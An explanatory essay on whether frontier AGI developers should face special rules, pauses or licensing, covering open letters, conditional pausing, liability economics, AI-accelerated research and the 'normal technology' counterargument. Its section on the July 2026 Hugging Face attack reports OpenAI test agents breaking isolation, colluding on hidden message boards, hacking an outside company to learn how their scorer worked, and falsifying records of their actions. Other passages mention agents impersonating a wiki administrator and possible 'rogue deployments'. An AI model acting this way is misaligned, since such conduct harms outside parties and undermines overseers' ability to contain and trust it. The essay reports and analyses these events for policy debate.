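# Should companies building artificial general intelligence face special rules, including points they may not pass until safety and governance problems are solved?

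## What is being asked of the companies that build the most advanced AI?

A few companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Since 2023, campaigners, academics and, more recently, the labs' own employees have asked for special rules on that work. Some want the labs to publish more about their work, while others want them to stop, either immediately or when their models reach an agreed level of ability.

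### Terms

What counts as frontier AI changes as models improve, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People write training compute as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. Compute is convenient for rule-writers because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only in testing, and even then imperfectly.

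Definitions of AGI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) requires human performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", which is a stricter standard than the definition above. The difference matters for any rule that takes effect at AGI, because under the stricter definition a lab could keep arguing that its model does not qualify while people still do better at some task. Superintelligence goes beyond both definitions and means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

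Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues point out that the intentions that matter might instead be those of a community or of society as a whole, so a model could be well aligned with its maker but badly aligned with everyone else. Alignment plainly failed in a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and, though nobody had asked them to, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

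Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used the phrase strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote that AI had not reached that point, although Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase more loosely, for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and said that this was starting to happen across the industry. A ban on recursive self-improvement would stop much of labs' daily work under the loose definition, but none of it under the strict one.

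Much of that work happens through internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model before or without public release. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appear to have been used this way, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Internal models can differ from public ones. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers see none of this. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

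### Three separate claims

People who want special rules for AGI developers usually make three claims: that building AGI carries unusual risk, that its builders should not pass certain points until they have met stated conditions, and that a government can insist on this while promoting AI in medicine, industry and public services. Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the others.

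Amodei accepts that AI is dangerous and has worked on its risks since at least 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he thinks 2023 was too early for a pause to make much sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He likens such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Other people who accept the danger doubt that a pause would reduce it, because the least cautious developers might use the time to catch up.

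Someone can also want a stopping point without thinking AGI especially dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, complains that no developer has asked humanity whether it wants smarter-than-human AI. His objection is about consent, and it would stand even if engineers had solved every safety problem.

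The claim about promoting AI divides people along different lines. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but no "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him and others with similar views. The two may be hard to separate, since the same general-purpose model may help a chemist and also write code for training AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to separate them. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI.

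### The range of measures

The mildest measure is disclosure, which requires a company to report certain facts but does not otherwise restrict what it does. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that regulators receive these summaries without the underlying test data.

Outside testing goes further because someone other than the developer examines the model. In 2023 a team from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities before release. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee, similar to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Either kind of evaluator may find a problem but lack the power to halt the work.

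Licensing provides that power because a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The United States came close to this in the summer of 2026 without passing a licensing law. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials judged its abilities to be similar to those of the Anthropic models. Nolan says the process had few rules and little transparency.

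Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Companies keep training models but take longer over each step, and in Amodei's version outside evaluators confirm that they have used the time to align and safeguard their models. A conditional pause is a halt that begins at a stated trigger and ends when stated conditions are met. Anthropic said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Under a prohibition, stopping is the default. Its supporters may still allow for it to end, but whoever wants to begin has to justify doing so.

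The order is rough because a conditional pause with a very high trigger might never take effect, while a demanding licence would apply to every new model. Most real proposals also combine several measures.

### How the demand developed

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, brought the idea to a wide public. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance, so that systems built to those protocols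 would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm and tracking of large pools of computing power. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

Part of the argument came from OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied that this point had arrived.

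The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time, or how to measure whether one system is more powerful than another. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and that a "race to the bottom" kept their executives from pausing.

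By then some researchers were working on a pause that would start with a test result. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers, or outside auditors, test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
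3. Other developers learn of the failure and do likewise.
4. During the halt, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once the safeguards meet a set standard.

The scheme could rest on public pressure alone, an agreement among the companies, a single auditor shared by several companies, or law. Pausing only when a model fails a test lets harmless work continue and gives safety researchers more capable models to study than an immediate halt would, but it works only if the tests catch the danger in time. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure, and called this one of the most important and most difficult parts of the design. They also worried that rivals who agreed to pause together might break antitrust law. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause on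 finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that statement is hard to disagree with because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold undefined.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stricter and much shorter appeal than its earlier one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only when most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supported going ahead. It sets no date, makes no comparison with an existing model, and does not cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence. It also does not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed or how much public support would count as strong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a requirement for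 adequate safety measures.

The scope of the proposed prohibition is a little unclear. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most", which would bring the prohibition into force earlier. Signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, soon counted more than 50,000 names, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety and 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence goes further than the poll result,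 because people who did not support unregulated development may have no view about a race.

Until the summer of 2026, most of the pressure came from outside the labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the change to 4 June, when Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Hugging Face attack became public on 21 July, and a week later employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

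They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and forms of governance that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. They argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country will slow down alone under competitive pressure. Society may therefore need a way to gain time, which it currently lacks.

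An early version of the page listed 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 there on 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces a tally of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind division. These are about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn. So the signatories were a small minority of employees, though an unusually senior one. Their employers also have a commercial interest in a slowdown that binds every company, since it harms each of them less than slowing alone.

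The modest wording brought together people who want different things. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought that the drafters had played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the text understates the risk, but he thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people sign without first agreeing on how bad things were.

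Within two months, in September, Amodei wrote that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models, not just have the option to. In late November he outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on AI-driven AI research. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training of its own, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI now wants to pace AI development too, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

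## Why might building AGI need rules that other technologies do not?

Governments let most companies build a product, sell it and pay for any damage afterwards. Nuclear reactors and new medicines are exceptions. Their makers need permission first, because a mistake could hurt many people before anyone put it right. People who want similar treatment for AGI usually rely on five premises:

1. The harm could be very large and irreversible, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems.
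2. Most of it would fall on people who neither built the system nor chose to use it.
3. It could arise during training or internal deployment, before any sale.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably predict what a model will do, or inspect it to find out.
5. Capabilities may advance faster than anyone can find and correct faults.

Other technologies share some of these features. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could start a pandemic without selling a product. AI differs mainly in that models already help develop their successors, so the time to notice a mistake could shrink with each generation.

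The case for special rules depends on fewer of these premises than the case for a halt. If the harm could be enormous and would fall on people outside the company, that alone is a reason for rules that apply before an accident, because a company that will not bear the loss has too little reason to prevent it. If harm can also occur before a system is sold, the rules have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

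A halt is harder to justify than other special rules. If developers could inspect a model and trust the result, a regulator could let them continue whenever the inspection went well. If capabilities advanced slowly, companies could fix faults as they appeared, as aircraft makers do. The case for a halt therefore depends on inspections being unreliable and on capabilities advancing faster than companies can fix faults. It also depends on the delay reducing the danger. People who regard AI as a normal technology, one that will spread slowly enough for existing institutions to adapt, tend to doubt both the speed and the scale of the harm.

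### The incentive gap

Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion expects to gain $100 billion by going ahead with a new model, but that doing so carries a 1% chance of $100 trillion in harm, roughly a year of world economic output. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, far less than its expected gain, while the expected harm to society is $1 trillion.

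| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from proceeding | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $500 billion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected result | $95 billion gain | $900 billion loss |
| Probability at which the gain equals the expected loss | 20% | 0.1% |

The last row matters most because nobody knows the true probability. If it is anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, the decision makes the company money on average but leaves society poorer on average. This can happen even if the company is careful and judges the risk correctly.

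The example leaves out benefits to everyone else, which could be very large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the wider benefits of this one model were worth more than $900 billion, society should want the company to proceed. But the alternative is usually to proceed later and more safely, so the risk should be weighed against the cost of the delay, not the whole value of the technology.

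The example also assumes the company cares only about money. Its executives would suffer in a catastrophe too, and some clearly worry about one. But an executive who stops alone gives up the $100 billion and may not remove the risk, because a rival can take the same gamble.

Liability cannot fully deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for. If a court ordered a company worth $500 billion to pay victims $100 trillion, they could collect only what the company owned, so the other $99.5 trillion would not affect its decision to take the risk. Insurers could not cover the difference, because their reserves are also limited. In the worst cases, there might be no working court or no surviving claimant. If several labs had similar models in use, victims might also be unable to prove whose model had caused the harm.

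Penalties for near misses would work better, because the company would still have something to lose. In the example, the threat of losing all $500 billion after a near miss would deter the company if it thought the chance of a near miss was above roughly one in five. But it is hard to imagine a court bankrupting a company over an accident that had done little damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

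The clearest recent example of an accident that did little damage but alarmed experts is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

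An agent is a running copy of a model that can use software tools to carry out a task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began dividing up the work. One of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that would likely ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group.

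Much of this effort came from the agents' wrong assumption that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The early account was that they were after the answers. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

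About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer rather than to hide from human supervisors. The falsifications they found were small tests, and the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers and moved through its systems until the company cut them off on 13 July. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the extent of the breach, because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

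Several of the premises fit what happened. An outside company suffered the damage, which came from a test rather than a product. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Inspection was difficult even with the agents' reasoning available. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they could not run the main model themselves. They admit they were somewhat concerned while writing that harsh treatment might deter companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions.

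The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation found no evidence that they sought lasting power or tried to injure people. It did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Amodei extrapolates from this incident to a catastrophe by supposing that a future swarm is equally misaligned but more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That could happen, but the forecast depends on neither alignment nor computer security improving quickly enough to prevent it.

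Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, describes the attack as a major warning shot and possibly the last. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks and impersonated its administrator. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. Human conduct is surely one of them, since OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before the public did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar escapes at Anthropic and dozens of lesser-known incidents across the major companies.

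Before the attack, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR look for this kind of danger in agents they used internally. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. "Minimal" limits the finding to starting such a group, which is much easier than keeping it going against a company that is trying to shut it down. Even so, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

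### AI's part in AI research

Whether AI will advance faster than people can correct mistakes depends partly on how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

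METR made a more careful attempt between August and October, when a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

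The uncertainty is large. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the pace was between 1.1 times the earlier one, which is hardly any acceleration, and 2.9 times. It fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the work. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help competitors.

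A new kind of training may also explain the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that dates from 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training. If so, the acceleration could be a one-time increase and not the start of a process that feeds on itself.

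Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, thinks that it already has, and that simply extending a compounding trend would lead to superintelligence within a year (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it measured a change in speed and could not establish that the gains will compound.

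Faster research mainly shortens the time between a model that is safe enough and one that may not be. It does not by itself make today's models catastrophically dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

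OpenAI's data point the same way but measure something narrower, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported this figure for OpenAI's models and proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards.

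Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. From February it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the average probability a model gives to the correct continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

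The new trend covers less than a year. All the test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the company concedes there was little of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend may be an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. The later model was far more useful, so most of the progress between them must have come from other parts of training.

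The bend may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. That would produce a sudden drop in loss without much help from AI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers did not see the same bend in two broader measures of capability. They hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

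For catastrophic risk, the most important limitation of pretraining loss is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns, among other things, to be honest and harmless (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A low loss therefore suggests that a model may be powerful but does not show whether it will behave badly. Measurement may also fall behind capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

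### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Estimates of the risk vary widely, partly because people are answering different questions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and people worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The survey also predates nearly all of the evidence above.

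More recent estimates come mostly from individuals speaking in public. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, gave three days of talks in November 2026 and recorded a podcast interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz does not attach a percentage to this warning, and he notes that there are many sceptics.

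In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two forecasters estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. To get a probability of disaster, each would have to multiply his estimate by the chance that such systems treat people badly. They disagreed about that chance too, including how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. They agreed that even the lower estimate is high enough to require a serious plan.

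It is hard to know how much weight these numbers deserve, because nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AI catastrophes, and even short-term forecasts have missed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This imprecision matters less for modest rules than for a halt. In the example of the $500 billion company, a 0.5% risk and a 10% risk both justify some intervention. But multiplying a probability that nobody can check by a large enough harm could justify almost any restriction, so a costly and lasting halt needs better evidence than a survey average.

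### The case for being able to stop

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, makes an argument that does not depend on a precise probability. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says that safe development requires three things: progress on safety itself, the ability to judge how risky the next step is, and the ability to hold back when it is too risky. He calls the last of these capability restraint.

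Carlsmith's basic case is that safety work takes time. If developers at some stage do not have enough time to make sure the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity, going ahead anyway may destroy humanity. AI systems can do much of the safety research, which he thinks is very important because human researchers are scarce and slow, but the AI systems need time as well.

Opponents can reply that no realistic scenario ends this way. If they accept that some do, Carlsmith argues, rejecting restraint amounts to saying that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". He thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", by which he means creating the option to slow down or stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. He does not conclude that development should stop today.

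The option to halt later is easier to accept than an immediate halt, since people who disagree about the risk can still agree that it is worth having. But it helps only if someone can tell when to use it. If developers cannot reliably predict what their models will do, the option is more necessary, but the evidence for using it may come too late.

Restraining AI development also carries risks. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. Restricting computing power offers some control because advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, but better algorithms are harder to monitor, and they make any computing power outside that control more dangerous. He also thinks an agreement that simply halts progress is easier to design than one that lets safety research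 continue and later approves further steps.

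## Can ordinary law and regulation of uses deal with AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give much more weight than Carlsmith does to the danger of concentrating power over AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should treat AI much as they treated electricity and the internet, by regulating how people use it and preparing for things to go wrong.

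Narayanan calls AI a "normal" technology but puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

### Slow diffusion

A new AI method has little economic effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

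Such caution is often justified. A tool from the health-records company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis.

Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds AI adoption so normal that it is boring. But *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, since they may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption by businesses also limits only the harms that come from businesses using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adapt. An AI lab does not have to wait either, since it can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends.

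### Capability and power

They make a different argument about loss of control: a system can be very capable without having much power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but doubt that a very capable system must end up with enough power to cause a catastrophe, because people decide which accounts, machines and decisions it can control.

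Ordinary engineering already offers ways to limit that power. Operators can give software only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect commercial caution to help. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

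They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can check both predictions. The one about persuasion matters more for safety, because a system that could talk its operators into giving it more access would defeat many of these controls.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

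Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to withstand harm and recover from it, than limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. Under a resilience policy, hospitals and power companies would find and fix weaknesses in their software, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic biological material, and governments would build early-warning systems. These defences work no matter who built the model, and many also work against criminals who do not use AI.

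Nonproliferation can fail all at once if someone steals or publishes a model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models trail the frontier by at most a few months, so restrictions delay access only briefly unless governments keep tightening them. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who released some. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years and have become core tools for defenders.

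Those precedents involve tools that did roughly what their operators wanted, so they are less reassuring about systems that may not do so. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release might provide that time. They also admit that their own policy of resilience has a practical weakness, because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and the US federal government is not known for being good at this.

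### Their response to the events of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in May in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson largely accepts their account of jobs, but thinks the dangers of AI are unpredictable enough to justify extraordinary government action. They do not rule such action out. They ask for a stronger justification the more a measure

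- acts on harms that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated;
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

Testing before release ranks low on this scale, and they consider export controls on chips modest. The restrictions US officials placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer would rank higher, because Congress had passed no licensing law.

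In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from August that gives early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. That is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models faster on well-defined tasks. But two case studies are not much evidence, and in September OpenAI said it had created an "automated research intern". The list runs to August and includes no essay about the attack on Hugging Face. In October, Narayanan was still arguing that AI is a normal technology, on The Ezra Klein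 Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

The words "unless and until" narrow the dispute considerably, because people who want special rules think the discontinuity may already be starting. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if the evidence changes. That would work if the discontinuity took years, but if it took months, legislators would have to act before the evidence was clear.

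### A general model has no single purpose

Many people who reject the rest of this framework still think that rules should apply to harmful uses. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself or shows whether the email is for fraud or marketing. Refusing such requests would block honest users too, so email filters and browser warnings are better defences.

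The British government took a similar view in 2022, writing that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and left the work to existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the release of ChatGPT later that year increased concern that this would not be enough. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models as well, but had not done so when the paper was written.

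The best reply is that some faults are in the model itself. If training leaves a model with a tendency to cheat or a hidden weakness, every product built on it may inherit the fault, and a hospital that buys one of those products cannot inspect the training. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument against concentration, noting that worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used the same software. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, inspecting it once before they all use it is sensible. How a model is used still matters for most everyday harms, so inspection would add to rules on use but could not replace them.

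### Who gains from special rules?

Compliance costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that brings in $100 billion, but 2% at a rival that brings in $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor add that licensing would leave fewer companies in the market, and fewer researchers with the deep access to advanced models that safety work needs.

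Anthropic is an obvious target for this objection. In June 2026 the company called for a coordinated way to pause, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for American air travel. Outside experts would test the largest models, and the government could block their release. Anthropic's share offering was due on 19 November, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The charge is that the June call helped the offering, because warning that a product is powerful enough to threaten national security also advertises it, and strict rules could protect its maker from new competitors.

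The timing is consistent with this motive but does not prove it. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025, and investors would be unlikely to welcome a government power to block its products. Some of the people giving warnings also gain nothing from the company's share price. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon decided to leave because he thought that neither his employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

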